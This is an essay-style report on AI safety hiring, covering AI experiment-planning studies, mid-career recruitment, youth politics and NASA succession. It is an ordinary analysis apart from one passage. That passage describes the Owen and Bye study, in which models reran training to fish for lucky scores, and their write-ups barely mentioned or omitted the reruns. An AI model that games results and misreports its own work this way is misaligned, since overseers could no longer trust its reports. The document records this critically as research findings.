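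*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI's ability to plan experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, the AI model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model wrote all the code, which separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts, recruited from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The experts and the AI models each had 40 hours on one powerful chip, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

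Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would typically reach the best expert's score in about 17 hours of chip time instead of 40. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

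Success on these tasks required little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the human submissions. The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

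In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder problem. They gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper on the human method did better but still fell short of its result.

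These headline results come from different models, which may explain some of the gap, although both studies also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the tasks probably explains more. Opus 5.5 excelled at improving a known score on a problem someone else had chosen, which is close to what a junior researcher does in a first job. Owen and Bye asked for a new idea, which is closer to what employers want from senior staff.

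Choosing among ideas is also hard for current models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give and the roughly 77% that a human researcher would reach. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent language-processing papers. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but there was no clear evidence that running the models' top-ranked experiment was better than running the one they wrote down first.

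In both October tests, the models also failed to account for chance. Training a model twice in the same way gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In Owen and Bye's test, both models reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them. The researchers had to check every result.

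Experience seems to matter most for this kind of checking. People at AI companies told MATS that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, then, making experiments easier to run produces more results that someone competent has to check.

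This helps the case for experienced recruits in the short run, but researchers learn to tell a real result from a lucky one by running experiments and being wrong. If employers give that work to AI and stop hiring juniors, they will spend less time on supervision now but have nobody to promote in five years. Some juniors will need jobs whose main purpose is to teach them judgement, even when a model could do the task for $282. Seniority isn't a lasting protection either. If models keep improving at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, they may soon be good at choosing and checking too.

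### What keeps older people out

Imagine Ruth, who is 46 and manages 40 engineers at a company that makes aircraft engines. She knows how to run a safety review and how to tell a director that a design isn't ready. She also has a mortgage and two children at school. To enter AI safety the standard way, she would have to resign, move to Berkeley or London for a three-month fellowship on a student's stipend, and then look for work. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 essay on recruiting mid-career professionals, calls this "a bit unreasonable".

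She faces other problems besides money. In the discussion under Bar's essay, several older people in effective altruism describe their experiences. One reader, who discovered the movement at 40 and was 50 when writing, had been invited into earlier jobs and had never formally applied for one before trying the movement's organisations. This reader thought that timed work tests favour quick reasoning, which tends to peak early in life, over knowledge that builds up with age. Organisations also look for signs of commitment such as volunteering and going to retreats, which are hard to fit around children. Some experienced people accepted an invitation to apply for a job, then had to start at the first stage with everyone else. Others got the job and found that managers with little experience ignored what they knew.

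Another reader listed age discrimination among the reasons for the movement's youth. Status may also matter. A 48-year-old wrote that older people may feel disrespected in a community that gives little weight to seniority, or worry that their peers will think they are taking direction from "a bunch of kids". But one older participant had never felt judged and found people of all ages welcoming. These anecdotes come from people who cared enough to comment, and they concern a neighbouring community, so they don't show how common ageism is in AI safety hiring. Employers could find out with little effort by comparing applicants' pass rates by age at each stage.

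Some barriers would be easy to lower. Employers can skip the first round for senior people they approach, and can give candidates a weekend instead of two hours for a work test. The loss of income is harder to fix, especially for someone who has to save for retirement.

### Headhunting, grants and short workshops

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends choosing people by their record and inviting them, since few professionals will give up a career after watching a video. Its model is Praxis, a weekend workshop for champion debaters held in Berkeley in August 2026. The organisers, Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn, used competition results to pick some of the best debaters of the past two decades, rather than taking applications. They sent the debaters reading and gave them two days of talks and discussion with people from the field. Afterwards they helped those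 who were interested apply for jobs and programmes.

Climaco's entry in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists 40 attendees, including 20 national champions from 2009 to 2026. A 2026 champion may still be a student, so Praxis is a better test of headhunting than of mid-career recruitment. It is also too recent to have led to careers. A reader of the proposal admired the idea but worried that brilliant debaters might "very persuasively convince us to pursue the wrong strategy". That worry is fair, and it applies to any recruiter who selects for a single talent. Headhunters could use the same method to find people who have managed a large laboratory or got a difficult regulation passed.

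Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, was for mid-career and senior professionals. Its organisers wanted people who had run organisations of more than 30 staff, had close contacts in Washington or knew cybersecurity. They covered participants' costs and promised support afterwards. More than 700 people applied. According to Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop applications*, the applications were so good that the organisers expanded the workshop, and they still had to turn away some candidates they wanted. So plenty of experienced people are curious about AI safety, but attending a free three-day workshop takes far less commitment than starting a new job. The number who eventually change careers will be a better measure of their interest.

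Someone like Ruth would then need money to live on. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* provide $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. The application takes about 45 minutes and the decision about two weeks. Applicants must show that they have already taken concrete steps towards the transition, and recipients must work on it full-time. Ruth would have to do something relevant in her evenings and then leave her job, with no guarantee of another. The grants are open to people at any stage, so we can't tell much from the total about how many older recruits they have helped.

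A sabbatical is safer than quitting, because the old job is still there at the end. Coefficient Giving says its transition funding could support people such as a professor taking a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety, or a management consultant who wants three months to look for a role. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* holds meetups and co-working sessions where mid-career professionals can try real problems from the field before giving anything up. A part-time trial like this suits people with families better than a residency on another continent.

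The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley whose residents created both Praxis and Lateral Workshop, mostly develops new generalists. One resident, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and designed a course based on their problems for researchers who have recently become managers. Training the field's own people is slower than hiring someone who already manages well, but it avoids most of the barriers that keep Ruth out. All these programmes are small. Kairos can support university groups at dozens of campuses, but nobody has built anything on that scale for people with established careers.

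### Do commitment and context matter more?

Some people in the field think the barriers to entry are useful. *A proposed strategy* suggests that a professional could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. A sceptical reader replied that difficult entry routes select for commitment, but conceded that family duties can hold back committed people too. The reader also thought outsiders would struggle to understand how differently people in the field see the problem, because few people can learn to adopt another point of view from a summary.

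*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a more practical version of this objection. An accountant or lawyer can do good work without knowing much about AI risk, but a programme manager who decides whom to admit, or a field-builder who decides which skills to train, makes judgements about the field every week. The author, who had worked in AI safety for only four months after organising effective altruism groups, describes even that transition as long and bumpy.

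A grantmaker quoted in the same review goes further and prefers to hire young people. The grantmaker argues that experienced researchers are usually more useful in research, but that the most important qualities in a grantmaker, such as initiative and shared values, don't depend on age. Experience in political advocacy may also teach less than people suppose, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. The grantmaker had started young, which is some reason for caution, but the point about feedback is still a good one. Experience is most valuable in jobs where people quickly learn that they were wrong, such as surgery or software engineering, and may be worth very little where people repeat a habit for years without testing it.

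But the argument about feedback also weakens the case for insiders. If nobody knows which advocacy works, people haven't learned it from years in AI safety either, and someone who has spent a decade in a legislature at least knows who can block a bill. People in AI safety may also underestimate what outsiders know. The review claims that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. A reader replied that the environmental movement has been organising people for well over a century, and that labour, health and religious movements employ many thousands of people who do the same work.

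Commitment matters most in jobs where mistakes are hard to see from outside, such as choosing a research agenda or deciding which projects to fund. A senior person with the wrong aims could do more damage there than a junior one. In finance, law, computer security and the management of large teams, good work is easier to recognise and the relevant skills take years to acquire, so it makes sense to hire for experience and teach the context on the job. Research supervision falls in between. On the first day, a machine-learning professor can teach a junior how to run a sound experiment, but the professor may need a year to learn to judge whether the experiment matters for safety.

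### What younger and older colleagues can teach each other

The field could also pair experienced people with people committed to AI safety. *A proposed strategy* suggests matching strong mid-career managers with co-founders or advisers who already know the field. Suppose Ruth starts an organisation that inspects AI companies' safety procedures, together with a 25-year-old who has spent two years testing models. Ruth can teach her colleague to run a meeting with a hostile engineering director, hire slowly and record the reasons for decisions. She has seen projects fail for dull reasons, such as a late supplier or two teams each thinking the other had done the test.

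Younger people are more likely to have learned the current methods at university, and one of Bar's readers pointed out that much of the relevant expertise is too new for older people to have studied. Ruth's colleague can show her how to design tests that a model won't easily detect, explain the field's disagreements, and introduce her to the people who hold each view. In return, Ruth will ask naive questions, and some of them will expose an assumption that everyone in the office has stopped noticing.

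For this exchange, Ruth and her colleague need to spend time working together on the same tasks, just as long space missions need departing engineers to overlap with their replacements. Each also needs real authority. If Ruth can overrule every technical judgement, or if her colleague treats her as hired help for the budget, neither will learn much from the other.

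## The case for a broad youth movement

Most young people will never work in AI safety, but they can vote, protest, join a union or stop paying for a product. Campaigners for a broad movement think young people matter most in these roles. They doubt that a field drawn from a few elite universities can win the laws it wants, because legislators who hear from experts but not voters have little reason to defy a rich industry.

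Transformer's spring 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) makes this case. For years, researchers, executives and a few policymakers discussed AI risk mostly among themselves, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence, but the race started anyway. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in the essay that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it allies with groups that have power of their own.

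AI safety doesn't yet draw large crowds. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres would draw far more, much as the nuclear freeze movement brought people with no technical training into arms control. McCoy also cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic that found women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Few alignment researchers are women, so the field is missing many of the people who are most worried.

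### What Encode won

Encode is the best-known youth-led group in AI policy. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15. At first she worried that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to biased or unreliable software. Friends tried without success to interest her in catastrophic risk. She told 80,000 Hours that she changed her mind only after ChatGPT came out in her first year of university and she began using such models every day. Encode now campaigns on deepfakes and child safety as well as on biological weapons and loss of control.

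It co-sponsored SB 1047, an ambitious California bill on the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Those ideas formed the core of SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. The earlier bill's provisions for shutting models down and restricting their release had already been dropped, and supporters also gave up mandatory outside audits to get SB 53 passed.

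Revanur's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that this law was weaker and passed in an easier year, since new reasoning models had already alarmed politicians. Revanur called these fair criticisms. Encode also shared the sponsorship with Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, and in its own press release it described the law as codifying promises that companies had already made. California might well have passed something similar without Encode.

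Revanur has a better claim to credit for one provision. SB 53 covers models that companies use internally before releasing them, and it gives employees a secure way to warn the state about those models. She says that industry lobbyists wanted to remove this and that Encode's negotiators kept it in. This is her own account, but it is specific enough for others in the negotiations to confirm or dispute. She also argues that the vetoed bill built the coalition and prompted the expert group, which is plausible given the order of events.

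Encode says it helped to pass laws in New York and Illinois too. New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment closely aligned it with California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the convergence overwhelming, so the New York law mostly extended California's existing rules to another state. Illinois went further and required the outside audits that California had dropped, which weakens the objection that a lenient first law limits how strict later ones can be.

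In Washington, Encode backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made deepfake pornography a federal crime, and a provision to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It also says it built the coalition that defeated attempts in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Encode had allies in this effort, including 260 state lawmakers, led by a Republican and a Democrat, who signed a letter against the moratorium. Nobody can say how the votes would have gone without Encode.

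These achievements are weaker evidence for mass movements than they seem, because Encode has given up the part of its work that most resembled one. It once had a network of unpaid high school and college volunteers who could call their members of Congress in large numbers. Revanur found that this rarely produced political results worth the effort. She also didn't want to claim to speak for a public whose views on AI vary widely and are often half-formed. Encode's website now lists a team of ten, who bring together groups that already know what they want, such as Nashville singers worried about voice cloning and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. Its record is good evidence that someone who starts at 15 can influence legislation by 21, which supports early recruitment at least as much as it supports a broad movement.

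### What young Americans think of AI

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do and expect more harm from it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February for *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. Two-thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among the under-30s, 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 14% expected a positive one. Among those aged 65 and over, 35% expected a negative impact, but 21% weren't sure, so some of the difference comes from older people being undecided. In each age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

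Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) also covers teenagers. In February and March, Gallup asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 whether they agreed with statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me". About half said AI made them curious, 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful. Excitement had fallen by 14 percentage points in a year and anger risen by nine, while anxiety barely changed. The margin of error was 3.6 points.

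About half of Gallup's respondents used AI at least weekly, the same as in 2025. Only 18% of daily users were angry about it, compared with 59% of those who never used it. Angry people have a reason to avoid AI, so this gap doesn't show that using it more would make them less angry. Daily users also became much less excited about AI over the year.

Gallup's respondents worried mainly about how AI would affect their thinking and their work. Eight in ten thought AI designed to complete tasks faster would likely make learning harder. More expected AI to hurt their critical thinking than to help it. Of those with jobs, 48% thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% in 2025, and 69% trusted work done without AI more than work done with it.

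In this autumn's Harvard Youth Poll of Americans aged 18 to 29, 64% of 2,024 respondents saw AI replacing jobs as a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). A year earlier, 59% had called AI a threat to their job prospects, but only 26% thought it a major one, according to GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* The two questions are too different to show a trend.

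The 64% figure does not mean that AI is a priority for young people. In Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026), rising prices top the same list of financial threats at 79%, and corporate power and trade wars are both at 68%. Earlier, in the spring, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked which national issue concerned people most. AI is not among the listed answers, although a few people may have named it in the 11% of miscellaneous replies. Many young people will say they are worried about AI when a pollster raises it, but few bring it up themselves.

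### Will the worry last?

A movement needs to know whether its members will still have this worry when they are older. An age effect comes from being young and fades as people grow older, while a cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them. A period effect comes from events that change people's minds whatever their age. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) provides the best data for distinguishing these effects. Pew has asked the same question since 2021, and the table shows the percentage of each age group who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

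| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

In 2021 the under-30s were the age group least concerned about AI, but by 2026 they were more concerned than every group except the over-65s. This change doesn't fit a fixed age effect, which would make each new set of twenty-somethings less worried than their elders by about the same amount.

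The arrival of a more worried cohort can't explain the change either. People aged 18 to 24 in 2021 were 23 to 29 in 2026, so roughly seven-twelfths of the youngest group were already in it in 2021. If none of them had changed their minds and 31% were still mainly concerned, about 89% of the newcomers, aged 18 to 22, would have to be mainly concerned to bring the whole group up to 55%. That is hard to believe, so many young people must have changed their minds.

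Events presumably changed young people's views, but the same events affected older people differently. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Job prospects are one likely reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski also blames poor prospects for entry-level workers, and points out that the oldest members of Generation Z are the angriest.

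In Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), Hrynowski offers another explanation, that many of these people came of age amid official warnings about social media and may have learned to distrust new technology. That would be a cohort effect, so the distrust should last. The anger among the oldest of them fits the job explanation slightly better, since teenagers have heard the warnings too but mostly aren't looking for work. If jobs are the main cause, the worry could fade once people have secure work, or spread to senior workers if AI reaches their jobs. A survey that followed the same people for ten years could settle which explanation is right.

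### Jobs, degrees and data centres

Evidence is mixed on whether young people are right about AI and jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

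These findings conflict less than they appear to, because an employer that stops recruiting graduates but keeps its existing staff barely changes its headcount, even though a 22-year-old looking for a first job notices immediately. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI, because something other than AI must have reduced hiring in the unexposed jobs, and it may have reduced hiring in the exposed ones too. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) mentions two possible causes, remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff.

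Young people probably overestimate how many workers AI has already replaced. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of respondents aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Dozens of people can report the same lost job, and few of them will know why the employer cut it.

*My message to young people is simple* (Hale, 2026) covers a new report claiming that worries about AI are stopping young people from entering careers in science and engineering. If so, AI safety and every other technical field would lose possible recruits. The claim is difficult to prove, because a weak market for junior programmers would put students off computing whatever they felt about AI. Alarming news also draws some people into AI safety, including many of SPAR's recent applicants. A student who doubts that engineering has a future might still want to learn enough of it to test whether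 AI systems are safe.

Young adults are also driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education, according to an October survey of 5,273 adults reported in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026). This helps explain why campaigners see data centres, which need a great deal of electricity, as a way to reach young people. Revanur has seen viral campaign adverts that treat data centres as the enemy. But someone who worries about AI's effect on the climate may not oppose a data centre nearby, and the neighbours who do oppose one may be any age.

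### Would the movement carry the message?

The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will drop the most important issue, the risk of extinction. He thinks AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. A moratorium on data centres might draw a large crowd without being good policy.

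McCoy answers that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The essay adds that every demographic group Seismic polled already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so the issue has little popularity to lose. This is a good answer about public opinion, but it is weaker on legislation. SB 53 addressed catastrophic risk despite those polls because its sponsors worked with people who cared about it. A larger coalition could have traded those provisions for something its members wanted more.

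Revanur tries to prevent this by deciding in advance what Encode won't support. Its general counsel, for instance, checks partners' child-safety bills for threats to free speech. She also admits that people with different aims unite more easily against something than for it. The coalition against the federal moratorium has held together so far, but staying together would be harder if its members had to agree on a federal law to replace the moratorium.

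A related worry is that people who join because of jobs will remain focused on jobs. Candidates have proposed a tax on AI use to deal with unemployment, but such a tax would do almost nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. McCoy blames both unemployment and extinction risk on unaccountable billionaires with no guardrails. This is only partly right, since a company that shared its profits generously and obeyed every law could still build something it couldn't control. Some measures address both jobs and catastrophic risk, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and a coalition would be wise to begin with those. Revanur's shift from biased software to catastrophic risk shows that people's concerns can widen, although it took daily use of the technology and she was already running an AI advocacy group.

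A youth movement would also lean Democratic. The Harvard Crimson reported that Democrats led Republicans by 63% to 26% among likely voters under 30 in the autumn poll. Half of young Democrats said they would definitely vote, compared with about a third of young Republicans. If Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, campaigners could lose half the legislators they need.

So far the issue has not split that way. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and conservatives who put families first helped resist the moratorium. *The kids are right about AI* (Abrams, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, sided with young sceptics. But trust in regulators seems to depend on who is in office. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate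 AI. Campaigners can reduce the danger by recruiting at churches, trade schools and rural colleges as well as at universities where most students already agree with them.

Violence is a more serious danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism have produced less violence than one might expect. That is reassuring about movements in general, but their leaders can still increase the risk. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down the labs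 a proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the language.

Most young people are much more likely to do nothing. In Harvard IOP's spring survey, 13% had attended a rally or demonstration in the past year and 5% had volunteered for a campaign. Half agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does. *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) reports that Harvard's pollsters think the key is to persuade young adults that getting involved can change things. Sherman, who now runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, takes the same view: "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference." A state law with a date and a named sponsor is useful evidence for that, even if volunteers did little to pass it. Organisers would do better still with a campaign small enough for volunteers to see what their own calls achieved, such as one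 to get a university to publish its rules on AI.

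## What space missions that outlast their founders show

A field can recruit people of every age and still lose much of what they know when they leave. Advocates of planned succession want someone to decide in advance who will take over each important job and how they will learn it. NASA's history is a good test of this idea, because the agency has managed succession well, badly and by luck. It landed people on the Moon with a control room full of people in their twenties, later went nearly a decade with very few young hires, and has kept two spacecraft working since 1977.

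### Apollo's young controllers

No one had yet steered a crew to the Moon, so NASA couldn't hire people with that experience. Doug Ward, who worked in its public affairs office at the time, recalls in *Is America's Space Administration Over the Hill* that the agency found "bright young kids out of college." In eWeek's account, the engineer Jack Garman remembers that he and his colleagues wrote their own procedure books because they had no predecessors to teach them.

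Popular accounts give different average ages for Apollo 11's flight controllers. Space Center Houston's *Apollo-era flight controllers* gives 28, FOX 13 News' *In their own words* gives 26, and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Apollo 11 Mission Control* gives 32. The figure of 28 probably comes from H. David Reed, a flight dynamics officer. At splashdown he collected the signatures of everyone in the control room and its back room, asked their ages and worked out the average. Only his figure has a known method, but it covers just the people on duty that day. The figure of 32 may include other shifts.

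Some Apollo controllers had to make very serious decisions in their twenties. Steve Bales was 26 when he noticed, during the descent to the Moon, that the computer's figure for the lander's speed was wrong by 20 feet per second. If the error had reached 35 feet per second, he would have had to stop the landing, as he explained in CBS News' *45 years later, Apollo 11 landing still riveting*. So people in their twenties can carry enormous responsibility. But we can't tell from Apollo whether they did the job better than experienced controllers would have, because there were none to compare them with.

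They also had good managers. Engineers interviewed by Smithsonian Magazine remember bosses who guided them without interfering and let the lowest ranks speak up. In The Planetary Society's *How NASA remembers—and forgets* (2025), Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who has studied NASA teams from the inside for about twenty years, explains how the agency staffed successive Apollo flights. One group would work on one flight and a second group on the next, while the first moved on to a later one, so each flight had people who had recently done something similar.

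This stopped when NASA's budget fell by two-thirds and the Apollo teams broke up. Vertesi says that the country "literally lost the ability to go to the moon", but it is hard to separate the effect of losing the teams from that of losing the funding, because an intact Apollo team with no budget couldn't have gone to the moon either. She is more convincing on the narrower point that much of the engineers' skill lay in how particular people worked together, and was lost when they scattered. Politicians had expected the engineers to carry their skills into industry and other NASA projects.

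### A hiring gap that grows older

NASA recruited many new graduates around 1990, then started shrinking and hired very few young people for nearly a decade. A new recruitment drive began in 2003, but budget cuts stopped it. By 2006 its workforce had a single sharp peak at ages 40 to 44, and only 24% of its scientists and engineers were under 40. NASA's analysts called this shortage of younger workers the "Gen-X gap", according to the National Research Council's *Issues Affecting the Future of the U.S. Space Science and Engineering Workforce* (2006).

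The National Academies' *Overall Assessment of Workforce Supply and Demand* considered the wave of retirements that many people feared at NASA unlikely, because only about 3.5% of staff left each year, half the rate for the federal government. Its greater concern was that NASA's own engineers had missed the chance to learn by building space hardware, since industry had built most of it for the previous decade or two. It also reported anecdotal evidence that some mid-level engineers were leaving for industry because so few senior posts came free. This suggests that low turnover can drive away the people who should take over.

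A hiring gap does most of its damage years later. Suppose an agency normally hires 100 graduates a year, cuts this to 10 for a decade and then returns to 100. Fifteen years after the cuts end, ignoring those who leave, it has 100 people with 15 to 25 years' experience instead of 1,000. Hiring more graduates can't fill that gap, so the agency has to find experienced people elsewhere or promote others early.

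NASA's large group of middle-aged staff kept ageing. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 56% of NASA staff were 50 or over. People in the largest age group in 2006 would have been 52 to 56 by then.

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society told Vertesi that in early 2025 NASA narrowly avoided laying off more than 1,000 probationary workers, most of them early in their careers or newly promoted. By April, nearly 5% of the workforce had accepted buyouts, which left NASA with its smallest civil service staff since about 1960, and employees expected further cuts. Probationary staff are legally easier to dismiss than others, but dismissing them would have created another gap like the one from the 1990s. With buyouts, the agency doesn't choose who leaves and may lose the only person who understands a system.

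The National Academies committee recommended a steady supply of young workers rather than occasional bursts of hiring. AI safety could easily repeat NASA's mistake of hiring in bursts. If its funders paid for thousands of fellows in 2026 and almost none in 2028, employers would be short of managers in the 2030s.

### Did Apollo inspire a generation?

Space agencies often claim that famous missions lead people to become scientists, and there are individual cases. Suzanne Dodd, who has managed the Voyager mission since 2010, decided on her career amid the excitement of its flight past Neptune in 1989, and she meets people who entered the space business because of Voyager. But we hear these stories from people who became engineers, not from those who were just as thrilled as children and chose other careers.

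The dates also weaken the strongest version of the claim. A ten-year-old who watched the Moon landing in 1969 would typically have finished a doctorate in the mid-1980s. Any growth in science doctorates during the 1960s must have come from people already well into their education. Congress had started paying for more science students in 1958, before Apollo existed, in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Because the money and the inspiration came at about the same time, a rise in degrees doesn't show which one caused it.

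Later figures suggest that jobs matter a great deal. The National Academies committee heard that enrolments respond strongly to employment. First-time enrolments in a field tend to fall when unemployment there rises, although graduate enrolments can rise for a year or two while people wait for the market to improve. In 2003, about 77% of Americans with degrees in aerospace engineering or space science worked in other fields, and 60% of the people working in those two fields had degrees in something else. Aerospace employed about 30% of the country's scientists and engineers in 1965 and 2% to 3% in 2002. Apollo may still have drawn many children towards science in general, but these figures show that inspired students need jobs to go to, and that a field can get good people who never studied it.

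The same caution applies to Artemis II, NASA's mission to fly astronauts around the Moon. A large young audience wouldn't show that anyone had changed their plans. To find that out, researchers would have to ask pupils about their plans before the flight and check what the same pupils chose several years later.

In *ESA's Voyage 2050 Long-term Plan for Education and Public Engagement* (2019), Russo, Alwast and colleagues doubted that anyone could repeat the cultural effect of the space race. They advised the European Space Agency to involve the public from the earliest stage of a mission instead of waiting for results, to tell the personal stories of the people building it, and to treat families as a main audience. They recommended spending at least 2% of each mission's lifetime cost on this work, or $20 million for a $1 billion mission. They work in public engagement themselves, and did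 not estimate how many scientists the work would produce.

### How Voyager kept, lost and recovered its knowledge

NASA originally approved the two Voyager probes only for Jupiter and Saturn, a journey of about four years. *Interstellar Probe* (McNutt, Paul and colleagues, 2021), a design study for a possible successor, gives the Voyagers' intended life as 12 years, about how long Voyager 2 took to reach Neptune. Both probes have since left the region dominated by the Sun's stream of particles and still return data. Voyager 1 is almost 16 billion miles away, so engineers wait about two days for a reply to each command.

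For decades, the Voyager mission relied on long-serving staff to preserve its knowledge. Dodd told NASA's podcast in 2022 that most of the team had worked on Voyager for more than 30 years and were well past retirement age. Ed Stone had just retired after 50 years as project scientist. Chris Jones, who had worked on the system that points the spacecraft, kept helping the engineers after he retired.

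Even so, much of what the designers knew has been lost. Dodd told Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, that people write down their decisions but not how they reached them. Her team built a list of retired colleagues to call when something went wrong, but by 2020 many of them had died.

The engineers who remain have had to work some of it out again. In 2023 Voyager 1 began sending gibberish, so they couldn't use its data to diagnose the fault. One engineer said they were "just shooting in the dark", Chang reports in *Inside NASA’s ‘big bang’* (2026). They eventually traced the fault to a failed memory chip and found a way around it. According to Salon (2024), usable engineering data returned on 20 April 2024 after a five-month gap, and all the working instruments were sending science data again by June. In March 2025, engineers successfully tested thrusters that had been dormant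 for two decades. One of them says in WBHM's *A broken thruster jeopardized Voyager 1, but engineers executed a remote fix* that the attempt could have made the spacecraft explode.

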